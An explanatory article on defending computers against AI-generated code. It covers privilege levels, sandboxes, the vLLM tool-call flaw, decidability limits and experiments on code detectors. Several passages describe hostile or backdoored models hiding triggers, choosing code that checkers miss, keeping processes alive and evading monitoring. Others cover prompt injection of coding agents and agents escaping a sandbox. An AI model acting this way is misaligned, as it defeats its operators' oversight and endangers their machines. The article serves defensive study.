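# Defences against AI-generated code running on a main processor, and how hardware could enforce them

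## How generated code reaches a main processor and what it could do there

A large language model (a model trained to continue text, including code) can write a script, a patch or a line of commands. An AI agent, which is a model joined to software that carries out the model's outputs, can run that code moments later without human involvement. The code runs on the main processor, or CPU, the general-purpose chip that runs a computer's operating system and programs. Separate chips called accelerators, often in a different building, do most of the model's own arithmetic. The host is the computer that runs the code, along with its operating system and data.

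Generated code is hostile when it takes or uses authority that its operator did not mean to grant. It might copy passwords from the machine, switch off the software that monitors it, or take over the operating system. Engineers can examine code before it runs or restrict what it can do while it runs, and they can build either defence in software or in the processor's circuits. A software defence is easy to change, but it runs on the machine it defends, where hostile code may be able to tamper with it. Hardware is appealing because a running program cannot rewrite a circuit.

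Generated code has become a practical concern because people read less of the code they run. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a way of working in which developers accept generated code without inspecting it line by line and judge it by what happens when it runs. Most seem to run it outside a sandbox, an enclosure that limits what a program can reach. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports a survey of 80 people. Of the 68 who used AI coding agents, under 40% ran them in a sandbox. Prasakis recruited respondents from his own contacts, a Zurich startup community and a university course, and he treats the figure as an informal signal only.

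### How a processor runs a program

A running program is stored in memory as a row of numbers. Each short group of numbers encodes one instruction, such as adding two values, copying a value from memory, or jumping to another part of the program if the last result was zero. The processor keeps the address of the next instruction in a register (a small storage cell on the chip). It fetches that instruction, carries it out and moves to the next, billions of times a second. An instruction doesn't record who wrote it or why. To run a script in a language such as Python, the processor runs an interpreter, an ordinary program that works through the script line by line.

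Without restrictions, any program could overwrite any other. Processors prevent this partly through privilege levels. Ordinary programs run in user mode. The kernel, which is the core of the operating system, and most drivers, which operate particular devices, run in the more privileged kernel mode. Instructions that reconfigure memory or control devices work only in kernel mode. If a program in user mode attempts one, the processor halts the program and transfers control to the kernel.

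A program uses virtual addresses, and the processor translates each one into a location in physical memory by looking it up in page tables, which the kernel maintains, normally one set per running program. On common 64-bit PC processors, a page covers 2¹² = 4,096 bytes. In the usual 48-bit virtual address, the lowest 12 bits give the position within a page. The other 36 select the page in four steps of 9 bits, each step picking one of 2⁹ = 512 entries in a table. The final entry holds the page's physical location and some permission bits, which determine whether the program may write to the page, whether user-mode code may access it, and whether the processor may execute its contents as instructions. The processor applies those permissions to every read, write and instruction fetch. A program cannot reach another program's memory because its own tables contain no entry for that memory.

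A program confined in this way could not even save a file on its own, so the processor provides one controlled way to reach the kernel, the system call. The program puts a request number and its arguments into registers and executes a special instruction. The processor then switches to kernel mode and, in the same step, jumps to an address that the kernel set when the machine started. The program therefore never has kernel privilege while running its own instructions. The kernel checks whether the program may open that file or contact that address, does the work, and returns to user mode. However, a mistake in the code behind any one system call can let a user-mode program act with the kernel's authority.

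A network card, disk controller or accelerator can read and write main memory without the processor handling each byte. The processor's page tables do not govern this direct memory access. A separate circuit, the IOMMU, sits between devices and memory and limits which addresses each device may use. If the IOMMU is off or badly configured, whoever controls a device, or the driver that gives it instructions, can reach memory that the page tables seem to protect.

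Code that runs in kernel mode can bypass nearly all these barriers. It can rewrite the page tables, change the system-call entry point and reprogram devices. A flaw in a kernel-mode driver therefore puts the whole machine at risk, even if the same mistake in a text editor would not.

### Containers, virtual machines and where the boundary lies

Forms of isolation differ mainly in the software that separates the enclosed code from the host. Prasakis sorts them on that basis into those that share the host's kernel, those that rely on a programming language's runtime, and those that give the code its own kernel.

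A container is a group of ordinary processes to which the host's kernel gives a restricted view of files, network and other processes. Code in the container makes its system calls to the same kernel as everything else on the machine. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for securing agents on the container-management system Kubernetes, therefore argues that one exploitable kernel flaw is enough for an escape, and that agents that execute generated code need stronger isolation than a container. One option it describes is gVisor, a second kernel that runs as a user-mode program. gVisor handles the container's system calls itself, which exposes less of the host's kernel, but programs that make many system calls run slower under it.

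A virtual machine gives the enclosed code a whole simulated computer with its own guest kernel. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart, sits between that kernel and the real hardware. Modern processors support this with another privilege level and a second set of page tables. The guest kernel's tables map addresses to what the guest treats as physical memory, and the hypervisor's tables map those to real memory, so even a guest kernel that an attacker fully controls has no entry leading to the host's memory. A microVM is a virtual machine with only a few features, so that less code is exposed to attack. Amazon uses one, Firecracker, for its Lambda and Fargate services, which run customers' code.

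| Form of isolation | Kernel that answers the code's system calls | What an escape has to defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | Host kernel | Host kernel, or nothing if the user's own permissions suffice |
| Container | Host kernel, with a restricted view | Host kernel |
| Container with gVisor | A user-mode kernel | gVisor, then the host kernel |
| Virtual machine | Its own guest kernel | Hypervisor and its simulated devices |
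| MicroVM | Its own guest kernel | Hypervisor, with fewer simulated devices |

The ordering is a rule of thumb. Prasakis accepts that containers isolate less well than microVMs, but he declines to rank microVMs against Seatbelt, Apple's policy system in the macOS kernel, because that depends on the threat model and how well each is implemented. Hypervisors have flaws as well. A news item beside Linux Magazine's *Linux 7.4 is "Much Healthier" Thanks to AI* covers PwnEscape, a flaw in Linux's own hypervisor that allows escape from guest to host.

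### Three routes from model output to running code

The simplest route is an agent that runs code it has just written. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that coding agents execute arbitrary code by design, since testing a program means running it, and that they have the same permissions as the person who started them. On a developer's machine, those permissions usually cover source code, access keys and configuration files that run automatically at the next login. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a sandbox for agents on Linux, describes single tasks that install packages, run tests and execute new snippets of Python dozens of times a minute, which is too fast for a person to review. The code starts in user mode, and it doesn't need a kernel flaw to do damage because it can already use the files its user can access.

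Generated code also reaches processors more slowly through ordinary software development, when a model writes a change, a person submits it, and it ships inside a program, a driver or the kernel. Linux, the open-source kernel that runs most servers, has the best public record of this. Corbet (2025) described kernel development in August 2025 as still relatively insulated from AI tools, although a debate had begun after the developer Sasha Levin used a language model to generate a kernel patch. By late 2026 it was no longer insulated. Phoronix's *The Linux 7.4 Merge Window Is Easily The Largest In Kernel History* reported 19,671 changes in the period when new work enters version 7.4, compared with the usual 13,000 to 14,000 or fewer, in a source tree approaching 42 million lines.

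That surge does not measure how much kernel code models write. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, spoke of "AI-triggered work", which could include human repairs of bugs that an AI tool found. Linux Magazine reported that he also attributed a small part of the growth to developers expecting 7.4 to receive long-term support. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that contributors had tagged 1,884 of 18,533 changes in version 7.3 as AI-assisted, about one in ten. The true share is probably higher because tagging depends on contributors' honesty. Some of this work affects sensitive parts of the kernel. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*, the maintainer of BPF, the part of Linux that lets users load small programs into the running kernel, was seeing more AI-written fixes than AI-written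 bug reports.

In mid-October 2026, Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reported support for dropping the tag, though the change had not yet been made. Contributors would remain responsible for whatever they submit. A defence that applies special scrutiny to generated code therefore cannot rely on that code being identified.

In the remaining route, generated code runs without anyone deciding to run it. The software that serves a model runs on a main processor. It loads the model onto accelerators, collects the model's output and converts it into a form other programs can use. If the software mishandles that output, the processor can execute text that should have been treated as data.

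vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, had a flaw that could let a model's output run as code on the server. When a model needs an outside tool, it emits a tool call, which is structured text containing the tool's name and arguments. The serving software has to convert each argument from text into a typed value, such as a number or a list. vLLM's component for the Qwen3-Coder model family converted arguments of unknown type with Python's `eval()`, which evaluates a string as a Python expression, so code in such an argument would run. GitHub's *vLLM has remote code execution vulnerability in the tool call parser* (2025) lists three conditions: the operator had turned on tool calling, the operator had selected that component, and the tool's definition left the argument's type unstated or unrecognised.

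The flaw is CVE-2025-9141 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. The vLLM developers fixed it in version 0.10.1.1. *CVE-2025-9141*, an entry in the security company Wiz's database, dates the faulty component to July 2025 and both the disclosure and the patch to 20 August, so the exposure lasted weeks. GitHub's advisory describes what the flaw permitted but reports no attacks.

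Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the flaw "Important" rather than critical because an attacker needs valid login credentials. GitHub's assessment also assumes an authenticated user, and both treat the model as only passing along the user's code. If the model itself were the adversary, the login requirement would be much less of an obstacle, because an ordinary request from an ordinary user could give it an opportunity to emit a tool call. The machine at risk would also be unusually valuable, because it holds the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or has direct access to them, along with other users' requests.

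### Three causes of harm

A model can produce the same damaging instruction because it made a mistake, because somebody manipulated it, or because it is hostile. Prasakis deliberately leaves this difference out of his threat model, which treats the agent as an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox, whatever turned it hostile. That is sound for designing isolation, which works the same way in all three cases, but the cause matters a great deal when examining code.

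The familiar risk is an honest error in the generated code. According to an account on SoylentNews, a language model wrote the whole of a patch by Levin, including the changelog, and the patch entered Linux 6.15 without any disclosure. The code worked but slowed the kernel down, which reviewers and testers had missed. Torvalds acknowledged that the patch had not been properly reviewed, partly because nobody had labelled it as AI-generated. The slowdown was not a security hole, but a memory error could get past review and testing in the same way. Such an error might destroy data or open a weakness by accident, but it would give someone else control of the machine only if an attacker later found the weakness. Because these mistakes are not deliberate, more tests and more reviewers should catch more of them.

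An attacker can manipulate a model through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, file or tool output that the model then follows as if its user had written them. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute asked agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI to check an untrusted codebase for security problems. Text planted in the codebase led the agents to run malicious commands on the reviewer's own machine, despite the agents' built-in safeguards. Milanov and Khlaaf conclude that developers cannot fix this weakness in the model, because current models cannot reliably tell instructions from data. They advise against using agents that read untrusted material and can also run arbitrary code. Their single demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed. Their advice also applies most strongly where nothing outside the model limits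 what its commands can do.

An attacker who manipulates an agent subverts the host by running commands with the user's authority, and the kernel may remain intact. If the agent can read an access key and open a network connection, the attacker can steal the key without breaking any boundary. Prasakis therefore defines two boundaries for a sandbox, one that protects the host from the code inside and one that controls traffic with the outside world.

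A model could also be hostile itself. Training might leave it with aims its developers did not intend, or someone with access to its training data or weights might tamper with it so that it usually writes sound code but writes flawed code when a chosen phrase appears. In this case, subverting the host means that the model's own outputs come to control the machine against its operator's wishes, by keeping a process alive after the operator has ended the task, keeping the monitoring from detecting it, or gaining access to the weights and other computers on the network. Such a model would be the hardest of the three for a code examiner, because it could choose, from the many programs that do a job, one whose flaw the examiner is likely to miss. It might also write the tests. The categories are not always distinct. When OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox and broke into the AI company Hugging Face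 in July 2026, Prasakis called the hack inadvertent, though the agents had found and used a chain of vulnerabilities.

Published designs often don't cover this last case. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) treats the model, any instructions injected into it and the code it writes as untrusted, but it excludes from its scope both the trustworthiness of the company's model and escapes from containers and microVMs. *Sandlock* similarly treats the host's kernel as trusted and excludes flaws in it. These exclusions are reasonable for tools that confine everyday agents, but they mean that neither design protects against a model able to find a new kernel flaw.

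### Where a check can stand

An admission check examines code before it runs, while a run-time check examines each operation as the code runs. The Commit Boundary pattern in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) combines the two. Software first parses the generated code into a tree of its grammatical parts, and a person approves or rejects the code after receiving it with a risk assessment. Approved code then runs in a container with limits on time, memory and network access, and a further step validates the result before returning it. The paper gives the added delay as 0.3 to 0.8 seconds when the container starts cold.

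Admission checks and run-time checks fail in different ways. An admission check can examine the whole program, including branches that may never run, but it has to predict behaviour from the program's text, and the inputs may not exist yet. A run-time check can use the actual values. *Sandlock* argues for run-time checks because an agent's behaviour is generated as it goes, and whether to allow a network connection can depend on the address a name resolves to at that moment, which no list drawn up beforehand could contain. But a run-time check can act only on the current operation, so it will not stop a program that assembles something harmful out of permitted steps over an hour.

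Human approval is another admission check, but NVIDIA's security team warns that developers who face constant requests begin to approve them without reading them. The team would reserve approval for rare exceptions and have the operating system block the rest.

How well a check works depends on where it runs and with what privileges. If a monitor runs in the same process as the code it checks, its instructions and list of forbidden actions are stored in that process's memory. Page tables grant permissions to the process as a whole, so the code can write anywhere the monitor can. It can alter the list, jump past the test, or make the system call directly. Moving the monitor to another process under the same user account adds only limited protection, because the operating system generally lets a user's programs stop one another and edit one another's settings.

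NVIDIA warns in its guidance that an agent's application can inspect a command before launching it, but cannot see or control what other programs do once the command starts them. An agent that can edit its own configuration files can also change the list of commands it may run, or add a script that the application later executes outside the sandbox. NVIDIA therefore recommends that the operating system block all writes to those files, even inside the folder where the agent otherwise works freely, and that users be unable to approve exceptions.

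The remedy in each case is to run the check at a higher privilege level than the code it checks. The kernel can enforce rules on user programs because they cannot write to its memory. It cannot reliably do so for a malicious driver, which also runs in kernel mode and can rewrite the kernel's checks. Generated code that has entered the kernel therefore needs to be checked by something more privileged than the kernel, either a hypervisor or the hardware.

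A hardware-enforced check is one that circuits carry out and that the running code cannot alter or skip. Whether a check meets this definition depends on which code is running. The processor's circuits test page permissions on every memory access, and for a user-mode program that test is hardware-enforced. Kernel-mode code is subject to the same test but can edit the page tables the circuits read, so a hostile driver can change what the test allows. Hardware enforcement also usually depends on software to fill in the page tables, configure the IOMMU and start the hypervisor. That software is part of the trusted base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the defence to hold. Newer checks, such as memory tagging and hardware capabilities, attach limits to individual pointers but still depend on software to set those limits correctly.

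These circuits also do not check why code does something. One script might delete a folder because its user asked for that, and another might delete the same folder because of a sentence planted in a web page. In both cases, the processor executes the same instructions and the kernel receives the same system calls from a process with the same permissions. A hardware check can keep code within its authority, but distinguishing the two scripts would require knowing what the user meant, and the instructions do not contain that information.

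## What mathematics says about recognising hostile code

Computer scientists have proved that no admission check can read any given program and always report correctly whether running it would do harm. The proofs apply only to a check that must be right about every program, so an operator still has several useful ways to check code.

### Rice's theorem

A simple search can settle whether a program contains the word "delete", but whether the program will ever delete a file depends on its behaviour. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, applies to any behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no program can read every possible program and always finish with the right answer about whether it has that property. The theorem assumes that programs are written in a language that can express any computation, with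 no limit on time or memory. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, gives two everyday rules that the theorem covers: that an agent uses only approved programming interfaces, and that it stays within its refund limit.

The proof builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard step from Turing's result to Rice's, which can be illustrated with file deletion. Given any program M and any input, one can build a new program that first simulates M on that input, with no outside effect, and then deletes a file. The new program will delete the file if and only if M stops. A checker that could always tell whether a program will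 delete a file could therefore always tell whether M stops, which Turing proved impossible.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it. Nobody therefore knows whether the program will ever perform the forbidden action, even though its code is easy to follow.

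### Cohen's argument against a perfect detector

Fred Cohen, who ran some of the first experiments with computer viruses, reached a similar conclusion by a more direct route. He set the argument down in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) and published it in a journal as *Computer Viruses* (1987). He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs, meaning that it modifies them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. The argument runs:

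1. Suppose that someone has written a perfect detector, D. Given the text of any program, D always finishes, returns either "virus" or "not a virus", and is never wrong.
2. Write a program C that contains a copy of D and runs it on C's own text.
3. If D returns "virus", C exits without touching anything. C then infects no program, so it is not a virus, and D was wrong.
4. If D returns "not a virus", C infects another program. C is then a virus, and D was wrong again.

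Detector D misclassifies program C whichever answer it gives, so no perfect detector exists. The same argument works for any other harmful act in place of infection. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) adapt the argument to AI agents. For any algorithm that labels every agent safe or unsafe, they construct an agent that runs the algorithm on itself and then does the opposite of what the label predicts.

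Cohen started with a given detector and then wrote a program to defeat it, so he did not show that any single virus escapes every detector. He pointed out that for any particular virus, somebody can write a detector that catches it. One of his sample viruses marked the files it infected with the line "1234567", so a program could find them by looking for that line. A virus writer who knew about the check could change the line. Cohen expected attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other.

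The argument also requires D to give a definite answer about every program. If D may return "cannot tell", and the operator refuses to run any program that gets that result, C never runs and the contradiction disappears.

### Refusing whatever cannot be proved safe

Franco and Gershenson call a guardrail sound if it blocks every dangerous program, and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones. Rice's theorem implies that no guardrail can be both if every program that behaves like a given harmful one counts as dangerous. An operator can still have a sound guardrail if they accept that it will block some harmless programs. The crudest sound guardrail blocks everything. A more useful one admits a program only after finding evidence that it is not dangerous.

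How much a checker can confirm depends on the rule. For each of three rules, Pérez-Acle asks whether some procedure could eventually confirm every program that breaks the rule without ever confirming one wrongly, and whether some procedure could do the same for every program that complies.

| Rule | Can a procedure confirm every violation? | Can a procedure confirm every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
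| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes, by running the program | No |
| Never let the output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Always answer eventually | No | No |
| Any of these, judged only on the first T steps | Yes, in roughly the time the program takes to run | Yes, at the same cost |

Observing a program perform a forbidden action proves that it breaks the rule, but a program that has not done so yet could still do it at the next step. Checking that a program keeps a secret is harder, because the checker has to compare the program's outputs under different values of the secret. If one run has output a number and the other has output nothing, the checker cannot tell whether the second has stopped or is just slow.

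The Linux kernel's verifier for BPF programs already admits only programs that it can prove safe. Pérez-Acle uses it as an example of a check that necessarily rejects some safe programs. With proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program must find a machine-checkable proof that the program obeys a stated rule and send the proof with it.

Pérez-Acle shows how to build, for any given sound checker, a safe program that the checker cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety issued by that checker, and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. A sound checker can never issue the certificate, so the program never performs the action and remains safe but uncertified. Nobody needs that program, so the practical harm of refusing uncertified code comes from blocking useful programs that happen to be hard to analyse.

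Pérez-Acle's simulations suggest that the share of programs a sound check can certify depends on the rule being checked. He examined all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a toy language. For 98.2% of them, sound methods could certify whether the program ever performed a forbidden action. For secrecy, the figure was 42.6% of the programs whose true status he could establish. In another set of toy models, a crude check that admitted only models containing no forbidden action let through 71.9% of the permitted models with three states, but 47.3% of those with five. These percentages do not carry over to real software, which is far larger and can be written to be easy to check.

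A sound check can also fail to cover the code that matters. Operators often give an agent a list of approved tools, which may include an interpreter, such as the one that runs Python scripts. Franco and Gershenson observe that the danger then moves from the program to its data. The interpreter passes because it is on the list, but the script that determines what it does arrives as input, so an admission check has to examine the script as well.

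### Finite machines and hidden triggers

Real computers have limited memory, so the theorems do not strictly apply to them. A machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states. If a program running without new input returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself for ever, so watching it for 2ᵐ steps is enough to determine whether it ever does anything forbidden. For one kilobyte of memory (8,192 bits), that is about 10²⁴⁶⁶ steps.

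No method avoids this work for every program. Pérez-Acle adapts Cohen's self-contradicting program by adding a time limit. The program runs the checker on itself and, if an answer arrives before the limit, does the opposite of what the checker predicted. A checker that is always right must therefore spend about as long on that program as the program is allowed to run. Franco and Gershenson prove that predicting the safety of an agent with bounded resources is PSPACE-complete. It is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving it. Both results concern the worst case. For many ordinary programs, a short proof that an index never exceeds the length of a list covers every input at once.

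A time limit makes it manageable to check whether a program is hostile, but the answer holds only for that limit. If an operator tests a program for one minute and then lets it run for an hour, the test has not covered the other 59 minutes. Harmful behaviour can start after the test ends. Cohen's sample viruses, for example, included a trigger condition that stayed false until a chosen date.

Inputs can hide a trigger just as well as the clock. Suppose that a program behaves perfectly unless one 64-bit number in its input has a particular value, in which case it sends an access key to a stranger. There are 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible values. The probability that N random tests include the right one is

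1 − (1 − 2⁻⁶⁴)ᴺ ≈ N / 2⁶⁴.

A trillion tests would have about a 1 in 18 million chance of finding the trigger (10¹² divided by 1.8 × 10¹⁹). At a billion tests a second, reaching an even chance would take about 400 years.

By comparison, an accidental fault that affects one input in a million has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of escaping ten million random tests. Some accidental faults are as rare as the 64-bit trigger, and testing will miss those too. But if the tests resemble ordinary use, a fault too rare to appear in testing will also be rare in use. This reasoning fails for a deliberate fault, because someone who knows the trigger can supply it on the first day, so the failure rate in testing is almost no guide to the risk in service.

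Testers can do better than random inputs by listing the branches that no test has reached and reading them closely, which would expose a simple comparison with an unexplained number. However, ordinary programs also contain branches that tests seldom reach, such as the code that handles a failing disk. Testers also cannot always tell whether a branch they have found can run, as the Goldbach program shows. Pérez-Acle tested that program for up to a million steps, and it passed every time.

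### What a run-time monitor can enforce

A run-time check avoids the problem of prediction because it acts on what the program is about to do. It has other limits, which Fred Schneider worked out in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He considered monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it just before it would break a policy, as most enforcement in operating systems and processors does. Such a monitor has a record of the steps so far, but no information about what the program will do later or would have done with other inputs.

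Schneider derived three conditions that a policy must meet for such a monitor to enforce it. Whether a run complies must depend only on that run. Once a run has broken the policy, no later step can make it comply. Every violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and each requires that some specified bad thing never happens.

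Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", where it permits every step, and the first file read moves it to "file read". From then on, it halts the program if the program attempts a send, and permits everything else. The rule works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending a message, and Schneider warned that some may lie deep inside the system. The program must also be unable to alter the monitor's record of its state.

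A rule about information flow fails the first condition. Suppose a program reads a password and then sends the word "yes". If it would have sent "yes" whatever the password was, it has revealed nothing. If it sends "yes" only for passwords that begin with A, it has revealed the first letter. The monitor observes the same message in both cases, which differ only in what the program would have sent for another password. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading, which prevents this leak but also blocks many harmless messages, just as a sound admission check rejects some harmless programs.

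A monitor cannot enforce rules about time, for two reasons. A rule that a program must eventually respond can never be shown to be broken, because the response might still come, however long the wait has been. A rule that nobody may wait more than ten seconds meets all three conditions, because a violation is clear by the eleventh second. But halting the program does not stop the clock, and the person still goes without a response. Schneider found that this second rule becomes enforceable if it counts the program's own steps instead of seconds. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refined his result by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of a second. A side channel leaks information through a physical effect, such as how long a task takes. It is difficult to prevent both because it is a flow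 of information and because the monitor does not control time.

Schneider's limits apply to monitors that can only halt a program. A monitor that can also suppress or insert individual actions can enforce some policies beyond safety properties, but it still observes only one run at a time.

### Why hostility depends on authorisation

All these results assume that somebody has already defined the forbidden behaviour, which is often the hardest part for hostile code. Neither the processor nor a detector that reads the code can distinguish a deletion that a user requested from one that a planted instruction caused. Suppose a routine deletes old files from whichever folder its input names. An administrator might run it on temporary files, and a manipulated agent might run the same code on the company's backups.

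The detector has to return the same verdict on the routine both times, so it must be wrong one of those times. A detector with unlimited time, working on a machine with very little memory, would fail in the same way, so the failure does not depend on Rice's theorem.

Cohen ran into this difficulty with viruses. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, fits his definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. So does a program he sketched that asks the user's permission, compresses other programs to save disk space and attaches itself to them. He concluded that detecting viruses by behaviour requires defining the legitimate use of each system service, since viruses use the same services as other programs. Franco and Gershenson treat danger as partly subjective, since Alice may regard a program as safe if it harms only Bob. For their proofs, they assume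 that someone has supplied an example of danger.

The checker needs the operator's authorisation as well as the code. The question is then whether the program stays within a stated grant of permissions, which is a rule about behaviour that a sound check or a monitor can address. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system built on this principle. A human writes a grant that lists, for example, the folders an agent may change and the hosts it may contact, and any program the agent writes must work within it. The design assumes that an attacker already controls the model's choices.

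A written grant may allow more than the operator intended. Eisenach and colleagues state that their theorems concern what an action can do, not whether the model should have taken it. If a person grants an agent access to both private source code and any host on the network, L3M will not block the combination. In the deletion example, a grant limited to the temporary folder would have saved the backups, but if the grant had covered both folders, the checker would have allowed the deletion.

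### Programs chosen to defeat the checker

An engineer might reasonably doubt that Cohen's program C matters, because programmers don't normally write software that contains a copy of its own checker and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Compilers and virus scanners are useful every day despite the theorems. Evans (2017) argues in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that general impossibility is no reason to give up, and that engineers should redefine the problem and aim for methods that work well in practice.

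Pérez-Acle's simulations support this view for programs that nobody designed to deceive. He generated 2.2 million random programs and found that 1.6% of those he could classify were unsafe. Most of the unsafe ones misbehaved almost at once. Running each program for 64 steps missed two of the unsafe ones, and 128 steps missed none.

He then tested eight checkers on programs written to defeat them. The one that ran each program for its full time limit was right every time. The other seven, including one that ran the program for half the limit and one that searched its text for the forbidden operation, were wrong at every time limit he tried.

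Generated code could contain honest mistakes or be deliberately hostile. Honest mistakes do not target the checker, so experience with ordinary software is a fair guide to them. A hostile model, or an attacker steering one, can submit whichever program the checker handles worst. Building a program like C requires a copy of the checker, which a model may not have. Hiding a trigger does not, because a hidden trigger works against any test that tries only a sample of inputs from a large enough range. If the model also learns which of its programs the checker rejected, it can keep trying until one passes. The theorems do not establish how often real models would do any of this or how often they would succeed, which researchers can learn only by measuring detection rates.

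A hostile generator's freedom to choose what code it writes helps it most against checks that admit code unless they find something wrong, such as test suites and virus scanners. It helps much less against a sound checker that accepts a program only if it can prove that the program obeys a rule. If the checker cannot analyse a contrived program, it rejects it, and any program it accepts obeys the rule. The attacker must then look for a harmful program that the rule allows, or for a mistake in the checker.

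## Experiments in telling benign generated code from hostile code

No detector that must always answer can be right about every program, so researchers measure how often detectors err. They run a detector on programs already known to be benign or hostile and count its mistakes. The detection rate is the share of hostile programs that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of benign programs that it flags. The two rates are useful only together, because a detector that flagged every program would have a detection rate of 100%.

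Researchers mean different things by a bad program. Some test whether a detector can recognise AI-written code. Others test whether it can find an accidental flaw, such as a missing check on who owns a file, or harm that somebody planted. Whether a flaw was planted depends partly on why the code is there, so two identical files can contain the same flaw, by accident in one and by design in the other. A maintainer who finds a missing check will repair it either way, but if somebody left it out deliberately, the maintainer also has reason to doubt everything else from the same person or model.

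### Detecting AI authorship

Authorship detectors look for habits of style, such as those in names, comments and layout. Code shows fewer of these habits than prose because a programming language's grammar leaves the writer less freedom. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) tested three dedicated detectors and eight general-purpose language models on solutions to 18 programming problems. Each problem had one human solution and seven AI solutions from different systems.

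Two of the dedicated detectors labelled almost every sample as AI-written, including nearly all the human-written code. Their accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing, because the test had equal numbers of human and AI solutions. GPT-5-mini did best when asked directly, with an accuracy of 76% to 96% depending on which system had written the code. Claude Sonnet 5 ranged from 33% to 71%.

Djire concludes that detectors go out of date as code generators change. However, the AI solutions came from systems about as old as the detectors, such as ChatGPT and Code Llama, so the results are better evidence that detectors fail on unfamiliar generators than that they go out of date. *AICD Bench* (2026) makes a related criticism of earlier tests, in which detectors scored well on familiar models and languages, but those scores gave little indication of how they would do on others. Code cannot always be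 classified as either human-written or AI-written. Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, describe a competition that included code written jointly by people and machines.

Even a perfect authorship detector would not identify hostile code, because people write hostile code too. *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites xz Utils, a widely used compression package. A human contributor who had made honest changes for years added a backdoor, a hidden way into the machines that ran the package. The backdoor reached prerelease versions of major Linux distributions in 2024, and an engineer found it by chance while investigating slow logins.

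About one in ten changes in Linux 7.3 carried an AI tag. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 changes are AI-written and that ten of the 10,000 are hostile. If AI-written changes are hostile as often as the rest, a perfect authorship detector would flag 1,000 changes, including about one hostile change, and miss the other nine hostile ones. The detector cannot be used to determine whether AI-written changes are hostile more often.

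### Finding accidental flaws

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023) tested eight language models on 228 code scenarios. The models' answers varied between runs, their reasoning was often wrong, and they did poorly on realistic code. Many current AI reviewers are agents that can open other files, build the program and run it. Researchers now test them on whole projects. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), for example, covers the coding agents Codex and Claude Code and counts their false warnings.

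Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, tested a popular coding assistant's review feature on samples from open-source projects with known flaws. The feature frequently missed serious flaws, including ones that let an outsider insert database commands, and commented mostly on style and spelling.

A more sensitive reviewer usually raises more false alarms. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) compared a language model with Bandit, a static analyser that examines Python code without running it, mostly by looking for patterns known to be dangerous. Measured against human judgement, Bandit found 21.2% of the vulnerable samples and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the safe ones, while the language model found 71.2% and wrongly flagged 22.9%. Language models also reject sound code for reasons unrelated to security. *Are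 LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that they often said correct programs did not meet their stated requirements, and that more elaborate instructions could make this worse.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, tested whether reviewers block flawed changes for the right reason. Their main test used 63 flawed pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a project). Nineteen came from project histories in which a developer's security fix had left a related weakness open. The researchers made the other 44 by leaving out or reversing part of the protection in published security fixes. Another 50 pull requests contained the complete fix and served as benign controls.

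Chen and colleagues' own reviewer, PRGuard, blocked 43 of the 63 flawed changes and 5 of the 50 controls when it ran on GPT-5.5. On DeepSeek v4-pro, it blocked 49 flawed changes and 4 controls. Chen and colleagues call all 63 cases malicious, but the 19 from project histories were apparently honest but incomplete repairs. They accept that a reviewer cannot infer an author's intent, and PRGuard treats everything the author controls as untrusted. The benchmark therefore measures how well a reviewer finds security flaws, whether or not they were deliberate.

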